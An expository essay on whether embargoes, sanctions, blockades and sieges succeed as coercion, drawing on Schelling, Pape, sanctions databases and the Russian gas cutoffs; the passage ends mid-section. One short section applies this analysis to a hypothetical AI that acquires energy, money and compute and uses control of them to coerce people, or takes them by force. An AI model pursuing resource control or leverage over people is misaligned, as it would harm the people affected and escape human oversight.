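# How well embargoes, sanctions, sieges and blockades work as coercion

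## What coercion by cutting off supplies is

Embargoes, sanctions, blockades and sieges are ways of depriving a state, a city or a whole society of goods, money or technology that it needs. Historical accounts date the first case to 432 BCE, when Athens restricted trade with the nearby city of Megara. The practice has become far more common since the Second World War. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, cites a database with more than 500 active cases of sanctions in 2023 and reports that about a quarter of world trade involves at least one sanctioned country.

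The party that cuts off the supply is the sender, and the party it wants to influence is the target. Usually the sender wants the target to do something, such as withdraw an army, give up a weapons program, release a prisoner or change a law. Coercion is getting the target to do it by threatening or inflicting harm. A cutoff can do enormous damage without coercing anyone, and many confident predictions about cutoffs go wrong because the people making them treat evidence of damage as evidence of coercion.

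### The four instruments

An embargo is a ban on selling goods to a target, or on trading with it at all. At the start of the American Civil War, the Confederacy, the slaveholding states that had broken away from the Union, withheld its cotton from export. According to Broadberry and Harrison (2025), in *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?*, the Confederacy hoped that idle mills would put Northerners out of work and force the Union to recognize it, and that fear of a cotton famine would push Britain into neutrality or, better still, into intervening on the Southern side.

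Sanctions are legal limits on trade, finance or travel that governments impose to influence a target and enforce mainly through their courts and officials. After Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, League of Nations members restricted Italy's access to credit and banned sales of military goods to it. They exempted oil because they feared damage to their own economies and a wider war. The invasion continued, and the members eventually lifted the restrictions.

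A blockade uses armed force to stop ships or goods from reaching or leaving a territory. The legal definition is narrower. Heintschel von Heinegg's encyclopedia entry on international law, *Blockade*, describes an operation by a party to a war against the vessels and aircraft of all nations, including neutral ones. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says neutral states have to respect a blockade only if it is effective, meaning the blockading force is large enough to prevent all access to the coast. The Union's blockade of Southern ports in the Civil War is the standard example.

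A siege surrounds a town or area so that supplies and people cannot pass. When Julius Caesar besieged the Gauls in Alesia in 52 BCE, the defenders sent out everyone too old or too weak to fight. These people begged the Romans to take them as slaves and feed them, but Caesar posted guards to turn them back. Blockade grew out of siege. Closing the sea approaches to an enemy port at first counted as legitimate only alongside military operations on land, according to Tucker's *Blockade*, a study of the law of naval war.

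### Coercing, weakening and conquering

The four instruments use different means, but each can serve several ends, and the ends matter more for judging whether a cutoff will work. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force, which takes or holds a thing against resistance, from coercion, which gets the other side to hand it over. Brute force depends on how strong the two sides are, while coercion depends on what the target wants and fears. Coercion also needs the target's cooperation, even if that only means stopping or leaving. The harm must therefore depend on whether the target complies. The target has to know what the sender wants and believe that it can avoid the harm by complying, since it has no reason to comply if it expects to be ruined either way.

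A state may cut off an enemy's supplies to weaken it, rather than to persuade or overrun it. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, calls this economic warfare and distinguishes it from sanctions. Sanctions, in his usage, aim to make a government change its political behavior, and the natural measure of their pressure is the loss of national income. Because economic warfare is meant to reduce the enemy's military capability, its natural measure is the change in military production. Broadberry and Harrison instead define economic warfare as armed attack on an economy, and sanctions as its peacetime counterpart. Pape's division by purpose is more useful here because it makes clear what would count as success.

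If a blockaded country's government never yields, the blockade has failed as coercion, even if it helps the enemy conquer the country. The blockade might leave factories short of metal and fuel and shrink the army until, after two years, the enemy can invade with little resistance. It can weaken the country this way without the government choosing anything.

In the American Civil War, the Union first blocked Southern exports to deprive the Confederacy of money for the war, and later concentrated on stopping imports of munitions, ships and manufactured goods. The South was defeated on the battlefield, and Broadberry and Harrison conclude that no one can isolate what the blockade contributed. They think this case is typical. Across three centuries of cases, they find that attacks on an economy worked best when combined with fighting power. They also point out that such attacks weaken the enemy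 later rather than immediately, so they suit long wars of attrition.

Governments are often vague about which of these things they are trying to do. Schelling wrote that it was never quite clear whether the blockades of the two world wars were meant to make the war unendurable for the people or to deny economic support to the armies. Nobody needed to decide, because either purpose seemed legitimate. He judged that blockade by itself was inadequate as coercion in Europe in both wars. The confusion has lasted. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for military practitioners, says the foundational doctrine of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff has used the vocabulary of coercion in ways that range from problematic to wrong.

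The same act can coerce one group of people and merely obstruct another. Schelling's example is the bombing of London in 1940, which might have frightened Londoners into fleeing. Churchill was not going to change policy over a few casualties, so to him the bombs were a source of inefficiency that made people late for work. A food shortage may likewise put unbearable pressure on households but be only an administrative problem for the cabinet.

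### Compellence and deterrence

Coercion can take the form of deterrence, which keeps a target from starting something, or compellence, which makes it do something or stop doing it. Schelling coined the term "compellence", which he discusses in *The Art of Commitment*. A sender can deter by making a threat and waiting, but to compel, it normally has to start hurting the target and continue until the target acts. It therefore has to choose an action that it can itself bear for as long as the pressure takes to work.

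Compellence also needs a deadline, and the sender has to say how much it wants. An order to stay put is clear as it stands, but an order to go back leaves open how far. The promise that goes with the threat is also harder to believe. A target that stays behind a line sees the promise kept every day that nothing happens to it, whereas a target told to retreat one mile has to trust that the sender won't then demand a second.

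Most cutoffs already in force are attempts at compellence, and their slowness helps in some ways. The harm from a blockade builds gradually, so the sender never has to decide on a single terrible act, and the target has no obvious occasion to strike back. The later damage appears to result as much from the target's refusal to give in as from the sender's persistence. Schelling compares this to a landlord who turns off the water and electricity instead of throwing the tenant out. But slowness also gives the target time to adjust and the sender time to tire. If the pressure goes on too long, the target may have nothing left to lose, and the threat of continuing then gives it no reason to comply.

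The American "quarantine" of Cuba in October 1962 combined elements of deterrence and compellence. President Kennedy sent the fleet to sea to set up a line and left the Soviet government about two days to decide whether its ships would challenge it, which resembles deterrence. Getting the missiles already in Cuba removed was compellence, because the Soviet government could leave them in place and Kennedy had to make the next move.

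### Dependence

In the classic account of what gives a sender power over a target, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that trade gives a state power over a partner to the extent that the partner would find the relationship hard to replace. He wrote the book, *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), with Nazi Germany and its smaller trading partners in Central and Eastern Europe in mind. Eichengreen describes two mechanisms in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, an essay on the book's revival. Through the "influence effect", a dominant state arranges its trade so that a break would hurt its partners more than itself, and can then extract concessions by threatening to end the trade. Through the "supply effect", a state uses trade to build stockpiles and shift its purchases toward reliable partners, which makes it less vulnerable to others.

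The volume of trade is a poor guide to leverage. Suppose that one country buys 90 percent of its coal from a single seller but could switch to another within a month at a slightly higher price. A second country buys only a tenth of its industrial chemicals from abroad, but one of them has no substitute and comes from a single plant. The second country is more exposed, even though it imports a smaller share. Leverage depends on the target's outside option, meaning what it can still achieve if it refuses and the cutoff goes ahead. A target with a better outside option will concede less to keep the supply.

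Hirschman's two effects also work against each other. Eichengreen notes that a country that feels the first effect will respond with the second. China has met American tariffs and export controls with tariffs and mineral controls of its own. The American controls also give China a reason to invest faster in the technologies they cover, so using leverage tends to reduce it.

### When a target concedes

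These conditions fit into a simple test. Let C be the harm the cutoff would do to the target from now on, after the target has adapted as well as it can. Let V be the value the target places on what the sender demands. Let q be the target's estimate of the probability that conceding would end the cutoff. Let R be the harm to the target from inviting further demands, since a sender that has won once may come back.

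If the target refuses, it loses C. If it concedes, it gives up V, it bears R, and there remains a probability of 1 − q that the cutoff goes on regardless. Its expected loss from conceding is V + R + (1 − q) × C. That is smaller than C, and conceding is the better choice, when

q × C > V + R.

Suppose C = 10, V = 4 and R = 2, in whatever units the target uses to weigh its losses. If the target thinks the sender is as likely as not to keep its word, q is 0.5. The left side is then 5 and the right side is 6, so the target resists, even though its losses from the cutoff would be two and a half times what the demand is worth. The target concedes if q is above 0.6. At 0.8, for example, the left side is 8.

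The test also measures leverage, the largest concession the target would make to avoid or end the cutoff, as q × C − R. This is 3 in the first case and 6 in the second, so a more believable promise doubles the sender's leverage even though the sender turns back no more ships.

Schelling's basic condition, that complying must be less bad for the target than the pain, is the special case in which q is 1 and R is zero. R reflects his worry about the second mile. A central point in Iacoviello's survey, which draws on a model by the economists Jonathan Eaton and Maxim Engers, is that q matters because targets that regard sanctions as permanent have no reason to comply and will put their effort into adaptation and evasion. Few people expect the American limits on China's access to advanced chip-making technology to end, whatever China does. When q is near zero, no amount of harm satisfies the inequality.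 Such controls may still slow a rival down, but they should be judged as a way to weaken it rather than coerce it.

More harm does not always help the sender, because the four quantities are not independent. The target knows that a sender able to do twice the damage can also come back with a bigger demand. Suppose C doubles to 20, but the target's trust falls to 0.4 and its fear of further demands rises to 5. The left side is then 8 and the right side is 9, so the target resists.

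A case from June 1945 had favorable values that few widely reported cutoffs share. French troops had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, against Allied plans, and threatened to treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told General de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew, and the French gave way. They depended entirely on those supplies, so C was large. They called the prize a minor frontier adjustment, so V was presumably small. The demand also had a clear end point and came from an ally with good reason to resume deliveries.

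Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and the test makes important simplifications. It treats the target as a single decision-maker, though the people who suffer and the people who decide are often different. It also assumes that the cutoff is certain if the target refuses. A target that doubts the threat, or expects the sender to give up early, will estimate a smaller C. The test is still useful for checking claims such as "they will run out of fuel, so they will give in," which cover only part of C and none of the other quantities.

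### Why the question bears on AI, and how to judge a claim

Some arguments about the dangers of advanced AI depend on the same inference. They start from the idea that a capable AI system would try to acquire energy, money and computing power because these are useful for almost any goal. They then infer that controlling those resources would let it control the people who need them. This second step is a claim about coercion, and states have long tested such claims. If an AI needed people to work for it, it would have to coerce them into choosing to, and every term in the inequality would apply. The history of sanctions would be a poor guide to the prospects of an AI that needed nothing from people, because it could take what it wanted by brute force.

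A claim that a cutoff will change a society's behavior can be taken in seven steps.

1. Start from the record of how often threats and cutoffs have obtained what the sender demanded.
2. Estimate the damage, which depends on how easily the target can replace what it loses.
3. Ask what the target can make for itself.
4. Estimate what will still get through by smuggling, re-export or exemption.
5. Check how far the target has prepared.
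6. Trace the hardship to the people who decide.
7. Count the sender's own costs, and ask how long it will go on paying them.

Sieges and food blockades show how the answers change when the target is almost completely isolated. When a claim is about a state or an AI controlling an entire supply, we also need to establish whether that control would stop leakage and leave the target without substitutes.

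## Start from the record: how often sanctions and threats have worked

Published estimates of how often economic sanctions succeed range from less than 5 percent to more than 50 percent. Much of the gap comes from disagreement about which disputes to count, how much a target has to concede, and how much credit sanctions deserve when the sender also used military force. A success rate is a sensible starting point for judging a new claim only if the researchers who calculated it made choices on these points that fit the claim.

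### The one-third estimate

The best-known estimate comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, which Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott published in 1985 and updated in 1990. They tried to collect every sanctions case since 1914 and found 115. As Pape describes their method, they gave each case two scores from 1 to 4. The first measures how far the sender got what it wanted, with outcomes rated as failed (1), unclear (2), somewhat successful (3) or successful (4). The second measures how much the sanctions contributed to the outcome, with the contribution rated as zero or negative (1), minor (2), modest (3) or significant (4). They multiplied the two scores and counted the case as a success if the product was at least 9.

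A case has to score at least 3 on both scales to count as a success, since 2 × 4 is only 8. A lot therefore depends on fine judgments. If a sender gets everything it asked for, which scores 4, and the coder calls the contribution of the sanctions modest, the product is 12 and the case is a success. If the coder calls the same contribution minor, the product is 8 and the case is a failure.

Sanctions succeeded 34 percent of the time by this method. The rate was 33 percent for modest demands, such as those over human rights, 25 percent for major policy changes, including surrendering territory, and 52 percent for bringing down the target's government. The last figure is strange because one would expect a government to resist its own removal harder than almost anything else.

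### The recount

In his 1997 article, Pape re-examined the 40 successes. He credited sanctions only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, did so after the sender had threatened or imposed sanctions, and had no more credible reason for conceding. Where the target also faced military pressure, he looked at the timing. If a government had lived with sanctions for years and conceded soon after a military threat, he attributed the concession to the threat, unless the target's leaders had credibly said otherwise at the time.

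Only 5 of the 40 passed. He attributed 18 to force. In six of those, the target held out until it lost a war, as when the Indian army conquered Hyderabad in four days in 1948. In seven, the target yielded to a military threat, and in the other five, a foreign-sponsored coup removed the government. Eight of the 40 were failures because the target made no meaningful concession. Six were commercial disputes, mostly over compensation for seized property, which he thought did not belong in a study of political coercion. He left three undetermined.

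Pape disputes some of the successes that Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott counted. They counted Rhodesia because white minority rule ended in 1979, after sanctions began in 1965. Pape objects that for ten years the sanctions had little effect on the economy and the government easily contained the guerrillas fighting it. The government sought terms only after the guerrillas had gained bases in Mozambique and more military aid from the Soviet Union and China. Pape also objects to counting the American sanctions on Iran over the embassy hostages in 1979. He calls that case successful blackmail by the supposed target, because to get the hostages back the United States had to lift the sanctions, freeze the shah's assets and bar American firms from pressing claims against Iran.

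The five remaining cases are mostly small. The Soviet Union released six British prisoners in 1933, South Korea dropped a plan to buy a nuclear reprocessing plant in the 1970s, Canada agreed in 1979 not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, and El Salvador agreed in 1987 not to release three convicted murderers. The most substantial case is Nepal, which had bought antiaircraft guns from China. Thirteen months after India partly closed the border, Nepal's king surrendered power to a government that agreed to consult India on defense, though the crisis was mainly about democracy inside Nepal.

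Five successes in 115 cases is about 4 percent. Pape also gives a rate of 6 percent, which excludes 30 entries he thinks should never have been in the data. That rate rises to 9 percent if the three undetermined cases count as successes.

Most of the gap between the two estimates depends on how to treat cases in which an army, a guerrilla war or a coup also played a part. Two of the six commercial disputes failed even on their own terms, so restoring that group adds four successes. Crediting sanctions with the three undetermined cases as well brings the total to 12 out of 115, or about 10 percent. Restoring the 18 cases he attributes to force then brings it to 30, or 26 percent. His attribution of successes to force also explains most of the odd 52 percent success rate for toppling governments. He attributes nine of the 11 successes in that group to force, calls one a trade dispute and leaves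 one undetermined.

Elliott replied in the journal *International Security* that Pape had mistaken the book's purpose. She and her coauthors had asked whether and how sanctions contributed to the outcome the sender wanted, not whether they caused it. Pape defended his original findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998).

Elliott is right about the method, since a case can count as a success when sanctions made only a "modest" contribution. But that makes 34 percent the rate at which senders largely got their way with at least some help from sanctions, so it can't support a claim that sanctions will work alone. Her coauthors Hufbauer and Schott came close to using it that way in December 1990, when they told Congress that sanctions would probably make Saddam Hussein withdraw from Kuwait, though it might take one to two years. Pape asked the better question for judging whether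 a cutoff will change a society's behavior by itself. His count is probably somewhat too low and is best read as a minimum, because his rules usually give force the whole credit, and a government fighting a war may give up sooner if it is also short of money.

### Low compared with what?

Sanctions can be a reasonable choice even if they rarely work, because the alternatives may be worse. In *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice*, the political scientist Baldwin separates the question of whether sanctions work from the question of whether to use them. Answering the second requires comparing the costs and likely results of every available option, and he complains that very few studies of sanctions do this.

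Suppose, hypothetically, that a government values a concession at 100. Sanctions have a 10 percent chance of obtaining it, and the government loses 2 by imposing them whether or not they work, so their expected net value is 8. A war has a 60 percent chance and a loss of 55, for an expected net value of 5. The government should choose sanctions, even though war is six times as likely to obtain the concession.

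Baldwin cites estimates that states succeed in 40 to 72 percent of the wars they start. He distrusts these figures because the studies seldom define victory carefully and often leave out the losses involved in achieving it. The figures therefore do not show that force would have worked better where sanctions failed, let alone that it would have been worth the losses.

Baldwin would also count it as a partial success if the target refuses to comply but suffers for refusing. He borrows an example from Schelling, in which an enemy who buys a bullet, and so makes you buy an expensive bulletproof vest, has spent his money well even if he never hurts you. Pape answered, in a letter that Baldwin quotes, that such damage does not turn "failure into success." The damage may well be worth inflicting, for instance to warn others, but it is not coercion unless the target complies. Baldwin's argument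 can justify a cutoff even when the target probably won't comply, but it doesn't make compliance more likely.

### Larger databases

Later researchers collected far more cases and also began to record threats. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes TIES, a database of 1,412 cases. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 of them and only threatened sanctions in the other 567. Nearly half of the cases are purely about trade.

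The success rate in the database ranges from 27 to 56 percent, depending on what counts as success and how one treats 388 cases that were still going on or whose outcome the coders could not establish. If success means that the target wholly or partly gave in, the rate is 27 percent when those 388 cases count as failures and 37.5 percent when they are left out. If negotiated settlements also count, even though the sender usually gives something up in them too, the rates are 41 and 56 percent.

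The Global Sanctions Database covers a longer period. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes a release with 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. The most common stated goal is defending human rights, which senders cited in 455 cases. About 40 percent of these are still in force. Another 40 percent or so ended in full or partial success, about 5 percent in a negotiated settlement and 15 percent in failure. Counting only the human rights cases that have ended, about two thirds were full or partial successes.

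Both figures are probably too high, because the coders rely on public documents and the senders' official announcements. A government that wants to end an unpopular policy has a reason to say it worked. Baldwin notes that politicians often state modest goals in public so that they can claim victory later. Felbermayr and colleagues themselves advise caution about declarations that end sanctions after many years, since the sender's aims may have changed by then. Even when the sender did get the change it announced, something other than the sanctions may have caused it, which was Pape's main concern. Felbermayr and colleagues also summarize a 2023 analysis of the same database by Caetano and coauthors, which found that senders were more likely to give up when the goal was human rights.

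The database also shows that few modern sanctions resemble a siege or a blockade. About 80 percent of the sanctioned pairs of countries in 2023 had no trade restrictions between them, only measures such as travel bans, frozen assets and arms embargoes. Complete bans on trade covered 3 percent of all pairs of countries in the early 1990s and have covered less than 0.1 percent since 2003. Felbermayr and colleagues report that complete bans work better than partial ones. An average over mostly mild measures may therefore understate how well total embargoes work, but there are very few recent ones from which to estimate the difference.

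### The successes that leave no sanctions behind

A more general bias, called a selection effect, could affect every count of imposed sanctions. A target that knows it would give in once sanctions began to hurt does better to give in at the threat and avoid the damage. Senders then impose sanctions mainly on targets that have already decided to hold out. A researcher who studies only those cases will see most of the failures but miss many of the successes that came from threats alone.

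Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, describes coercion as a sequence of moves. The sender threatens sanctions, and the target complies or stands firm. If the target stands firm, the sender either backs down or imposes the sanctions. Sanctions hurt both sides, so both would prefer to reach the same outcome without them. If each side knew exactly what the other would do, and the demand could be split into parts, the sender would threaten only when the target was going to yield and would never need to impose sanctions. In practice, senders do impose them. In the models he reviews, this happens because governments misjudge each other's resolve, fear that conceding now will weaken them in later disputes, or are disputing something that is hard to divide.

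In a hypothetical set of 100 threats, the target gives in at once in 40 cases, the sender drops the matter in 20, and the sender imposes sanctions in the remaining 40. Eight of those last 40 targets then give in, so imposed sanctions succeed 20 percent of the time. But threatening sanctions, and sometimes imposing them, succeeds in 48 of the 100 cases. Among the 60 disputes that end before any sanctions begin, 40 end in success, or 67 percent.

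All three rates are correct, but they apply to different situations. The 48 percent rate applies to a new threat, and the 20 percent rate applies to an embargo already in force, because its target has already heard the threat and refused. The selection effect means sanctions can be a better policy than they look, but it is no reason for optimism about a particular cutoff that has already begun.

To test for the effect, Drezner needed disputes in which threats are documented. Threats over security are often secret, and only five of the cases collected by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott ended with a threat. He therefore used 195 cases in which the United States threatened or imposed sanctions over trade barriers, labor standards or environmental protection, because American law sets out official steps for making such threats. The target made significant concessions in 66.7 percent of disputes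 that ended without sanctions and 41.7 percent of those in which the United States imposed them. The gap was widest over labor standards, where 15 of 26 threats succeeded and none of the seven imposed sanctions did. The evidence for a gap was weakest over trade, where the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Like the third rate in the invented example, the 66.7 percent figure leaves out every threat that failed and led to sanctions. If all 195 cases began with a threat, 90 of them, or 46 percent, succeeded at the threat stage. Another 25 succeeded later, so threats and sanctions together worked 59 percent of the time.

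It is less clear how far these results apply to disputes about war or territory. Pape would exclude trade disputes altogether. Drezner replies that a demand to rewrite another country's laws is political, and that even if success is rarer when the stakes are higher, targets who are going to yield should still yield early. He adds some evidence from security disputes. One database recorded five Russian uses of sanctions in the 1990s, with a 40 percent success rate, while his own search, which included threats, found 39 cases, with a 59 percent success rate. This supports the existence of a selection effect, but its size in American trade law cases is a poor guide to its size in a confrontation over territory.

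### How large is the selection effect?

The TIES data allow a more direct check. In *Talking to the Hand*, Morgan and Kobayashi (2021) traced the outcomes of the 625 recorded threats for which they had the necessary information, counting only full or partial concessions as success. Their cases can be compared with the invented example.

| | Invented example | Morgan and Kobayashi |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 100 | 625 |
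| Target gives in to the threat | 40 | 134 |
| Sender does not impose sanctions | 20 | 206 |
| Sender imposes sanctions | 40 | 285 |
| Target gives in after that | 8 | 93 |
| Success rate of imposed sanctions | 20 percent | 33 percent |
| Success rate of all threats | 48 percent | 36 percent |

Counting threats more than doubles the success rate in the invented example but adds about four percentage points in the real data. The increase is similar across the whole database under its looser definition of success, which includes settlements, with rates of 37 percent for imposed sanctions and 41 percent for all cases. Felbermayr and colleagues write that targets change their policies in more than half of cases once threats are included. In the 2014 data, the rate is that high only if settlements are counted and every case without a known outcome is dropped, and those two choices raise it far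 more than including threats does.

Morgan and Kobayashi also tested the reasoning behind the selection effect, using a bargaining model that Morgan co-wrote in 1999. Under the model, threats should work better when the issue matters more to the sender, but in the data they worked worse, if anything. Senders should also be less likely to impose sanctions that would be very costly to the target, because a target that has defied such a threat must be unusually tough. In the data, senders were more likely to impose them. Morgan and Kobayashi conclude that senders and targets seem to pay little attention to each other, at least in the way the theory requires.

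*Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) supports the same conclusion, using an earlier version of TIES to test what predicts success. Previous studies had contradicted each other. For example, some found that sanctions work better against allies, some that they work worse, and some that it makes no difference. Such results depend on which factors researchers include in a statistical model, so this team took 18 factors from the literature and ran every possible combination, 262,143 models in all. Only high costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution were reliably linked to success for both threats and imposed sanctions.

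Neither link faded among imposed sanctions. If the selection effect were very strong, both should have, because targets that feared heavy costs would have given in earlier, leaving those that did not care. Most of the other factors changed in strength or direction with the model or the stage. Financial sanctions, for example, tended to do worse as threats and better once imposed. Some of these shifts may well come from selection, as Bapat and colleagues suggest, but they are too unstable to support a large correction. This instability is also a reason to distrust confident claims that sanctions work best on allies or when aimed at elites.

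Their result on costs conflicts with Pape's finding of no statistically significant relation between a target's economic loss and the success of sanctions. But Pape had only five clear successes, so he was very unlikely to detect a relation. Their larger sample deserves more weight. It supports the view that heavier damage makes success more likely, but it doesn't show that heavy damage is usually enough.

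No database can record every case of successful deterrence, because a government may abandon a nuclear test when it expects sanctions, before anyone has threatened it. Missing these cases makes all of these counts understate how often sanctions work. Drezner points out that the bias can also run the other way, since senders may not make threats they expect to fail. The recorded threats would then succeed more often than threats backing randomly chosen demands.

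### A range for each kind of demand

An average over all cases mixes small demands, such as freeing a prisoner, with large ones, such as giving up a province. Combining the original scoring with the recount gives a range for each kind of political demand. The middle column below includes the cases that Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott scored as successes, except those Pape attributes to force, which are treated as failures of sanctions. The last column includes only the five cases Pape considers clear successes.

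| Demand | Original success rate | Without successes due to force | Clear successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limited political change | 33 percent | 31 percent | 8 percent |
| A major change of policy, including giving up territory | 25 percent | 15 percent | 5 percent |
| An end to a minor military campaign | 33 percent | 11 percent | 0 percent |
| The fall of the target's government | 52 percent | 10 percent | 0 percent |

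For sanctions already in force and working without military help, a defensible starting estimate of the success rate is 10 to 30 percent for a limited political demand, 5 to 15 percent for a major one, and 0 to 10 percent for stopping a military campaign or bringing down a government. These ranges are rough because each is based on only 18 to 51 cases. Senders report a 40 percent success rate on human rights, which is above the range for limited demands, but that figure is based on their own announcements. Sanctions succeed more often in disputes over trade, labor and environmental rules, perhaps 30 to 50 percent of the time once they are in place, judging by Drezner's American cases.

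The estimated chance of success should be a few points higher for a threat that the sender has not yet carried out, and for a cutoff that is very costly to the target or backed by an international institution. It should be lower for a cutoff that has already run for years. In Pape's count, the clear and undetermined successes took 14 months on average, while the cases eventually decided by force had averaged 30.

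## Estimate the damage: substitution and the Russian gas cutoffs

High costs to the target were one of the few factors reliably associated with success in the sanctions record, so the next step is to estimate what a particular cutoff would cost. The damage is greater than the target's small spending on the resource suggests, but less than the complete economic halt that people often predict when they call the resource essential. Estimates made in these two ways can differ by a factor of 25.

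### Two bad estimates and a better one

Multiplying energy's share of a country's costs by the fraction of energy cut off can understate the damage. If energy makes up 4 percent of costs and a cutoff removes a tenth of it, this method gives a loss of 0.4 percent of output. It values all the lost energy at the old price, which measures only what the least valuable unit in use is worth to its buyer. As a shortage deepens, users give up units worth more and more. A factory might pay €100 for a day's gas and lose €5,000 of output without it.

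When energy is short, firms can change fuels, waste less, or import the products that take the most energy to make. Calling energy essential amounts to assuming instead that every unit of output needs a fixed amount of it. On that assumption, a tenth less energy would mean a tenth less output, however small the energy bill was, because a tenth of the workers and machines would be idle.

The standard formula covers both extremes and everything between them. It uses the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of zero, no replacement is possible. At 0.1, a doubling of the energy price relative to other inputs makes users cut energy by about 7 percent relative to those inputs. Let a be the input's share of costs before the cutoff, e the fraction of the input that is left, and s the elasticity. Output relative to its earlier level is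 then

[a × e^((s−1)/s) + (1−a)]^(s/(s−1)).

In the example, a is 0.04 and e is 0.9. If s is 0.1, the first exponent is −9, and 0.9 to that power is about 2.58. The bracket comes to 0.04 × 2.58 + 0.96, or about 1.063. Raising that to the power −1/9 gives 0.993, so output falls by about 0.7 percent. At s = 0.04 it falls by about 1.6 percent. As s approaches zero, the loss approaches the full 10 percent.

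The same formula gives very different results for deeper cuts:

| Input lost | Output lost if s = 0 | s = 0.04 | s = 0.1 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 percent | 1.6 percent | 0.7 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 20 percent | 20 percent | 8.9 percent | 2.5 percent | 0.9 percent |
| 30 percent | 30 percent | 20 percent | 7.2 percent | 1.4 percent |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 43 percent | 29 percent | 2.7 percent |

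A little substitution prevents most of the damage from a small cut, but a much smaller share of the damage from a large one. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.04, tripling the cut from 10 to 30 percent makes the loss more than twelve times as large. The estimated damage therefore depends heavily on how much of the lost supply the target can replace from elsewhere before users have to consume less.

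An input's cost share also affects the loss, except when s is zero. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, calculate that at an elasticity of 0.05, losing 20 percent of an input reduces output by 2.7 percent if the input's share is 1 percent, and by 4.5 percent if its share is 2 percent. In rich economies, gas has a share of roughly 1 percent and oil roughly 2 percent, which is one reason to expect an oil shock to reduce output more.

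Elasticities of substitution are hard to measure, and they depend on how long people have to adjust and whether one considers a single plant or the whole economy. A glassmaker probably can't switch a furnace from gas to oil overnight, but it may be able to in a few months. If it can't, its customers may be able to import glass. So even if an engineer is right that a plant has no substitute for gas, the country may still have one.

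Because of this uncertainty, it helps to check a forecast against the spending it implies. If an input becomes a severe bottleneck, its price rises so much that it takes up a much larger share of national spending. Moll and colleagues approximate the proportional loss as the size of the cut multiplied by the average of the input's share before and after. They measure the cut in logarithms, so a 30 percent fall counts as 0.36. If gas starts at 1.2 percent of spending and rises to 4.8 percent, the average is 3 percent and the loss is about 1 percent. For the same cut to cause a 10 percent loss, gas would have to take up more than half of national spending, and anyone who predicts a collapse should be able to explain why that is plausible.

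### Olson and the "essential" good

Long before the dispute over Russian gas, the economist Mancur Olson rejected the idea that any one commodity was essential in an integrated market economy, according to *Economic Warfare*, a column from the economics site VoxEU reprinted by Naked Capitalism. In *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), he asked how Britain, which relied on trade more than any other country, got through the Napoleonic War and two world wars without famine. Food was widely thought of as essential, and German leaders in both world wars sent submarines to cut off Britain's food imports.

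His reason was that the uses of a good differ in value. Grain is used for bread, but also for cattle feed and beer. When grain runs short, people can eat some of what the cattle would have eaten, and farmers can plow up pasture to grow more. The country gives up the least valuable uses first, so it may be able to lose a shipload of food without losing any indispensable use.

This argument holds only if prices or officials move the good from less valuable uses to more valuable ones, and if enough is left for the more valuable ones. A poor family may go hungry while a rich one still eats beef. In a city with no cattle and no farmland, a food shortage reaches the vital uses almost at once. The last row of the table shows that losing half the supply is ruinous even with some substitution.

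### Ukraine, 2006 to 2015

Russia's gas cutoffs are a good test of substitution because the target often seemed to have no other supplier. On January 1, 2006, Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas exporter, stopped supplying Ukraine after demanding $230 per thousand cubic meters, up from $50. Deliveries to other countries also fell because they used the same pipelines. Within four days the two sides agreed on a price of $95 for a blend of Russian and Central Asian gas.

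The second cutoff was much more severe. Gazprom stopped Ukraine's supply on January 1, 2009, after another dispute over prices and debts, and all flows through Ukraine to the rest of Europe stopped on January 7. Bulgaria and Slovakia lost almost all their gas. Flows resumed about two weeks later, after Ukraine signed a ten-year contract that tied its gas price to the price of oil.

Both cutoffs achieved something as commercial pressure. Moscow's political aims are harder to establish, but many observers thought it also wanted to punish Ukraine for turning toward the West after the Orange Revolution of 2004. If so, the pressure had little visible effect. In 2008, between the two cutoffs, Ukraine's leaders asked NATO for a formal path to membership. Russia did obtain a large political concession in 2010, when Ukraine extended the lease on the Russian naval base in Crimea. But by then Ukraine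 had a president who favored closer ties with Russia, and Russia got the extension by offering cheaper gas rather than by cutting off supplies.

Gazprom cut Ukraine off again for almost six months in 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea. Ukraine turned to traders in the European Union, who sent gas, some of it originally Russian, back east through the pipelines. Ukraine stopped buying directly from Russia in November 2015. The repeated pressure had helped create an alternative that Ukraine lacked in 2006.

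### The cutoffs of 2022

Russia began to reduce gas supplies to the rest of Europe before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. From the summer of 2021, according to Moll and colleagues, it held back almost 20 percent of its usual pipeline deliveries, and Gazprom kept the large German storage sites under its control nearly empty. Gas prices rose from under €20 per megawatt-hour at the start of 2021 to a peak of almost €150 in December.

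On March 31, 2022, President Putin decreed that buyers had to pay for gas in rubles, contrary to their contracts. Some large buyers accepted. Gazprom cut off companies in Poland, Bulgaria, Finland, the Netherlands, Denmark and Latvia that refused. In June it reduced the flow through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline to Germany, to 40 percent of capacity. It later cut the flow to 20 percent and stopped it at the end of August. Underwater explosions destroyed the pipeline four weeks later.

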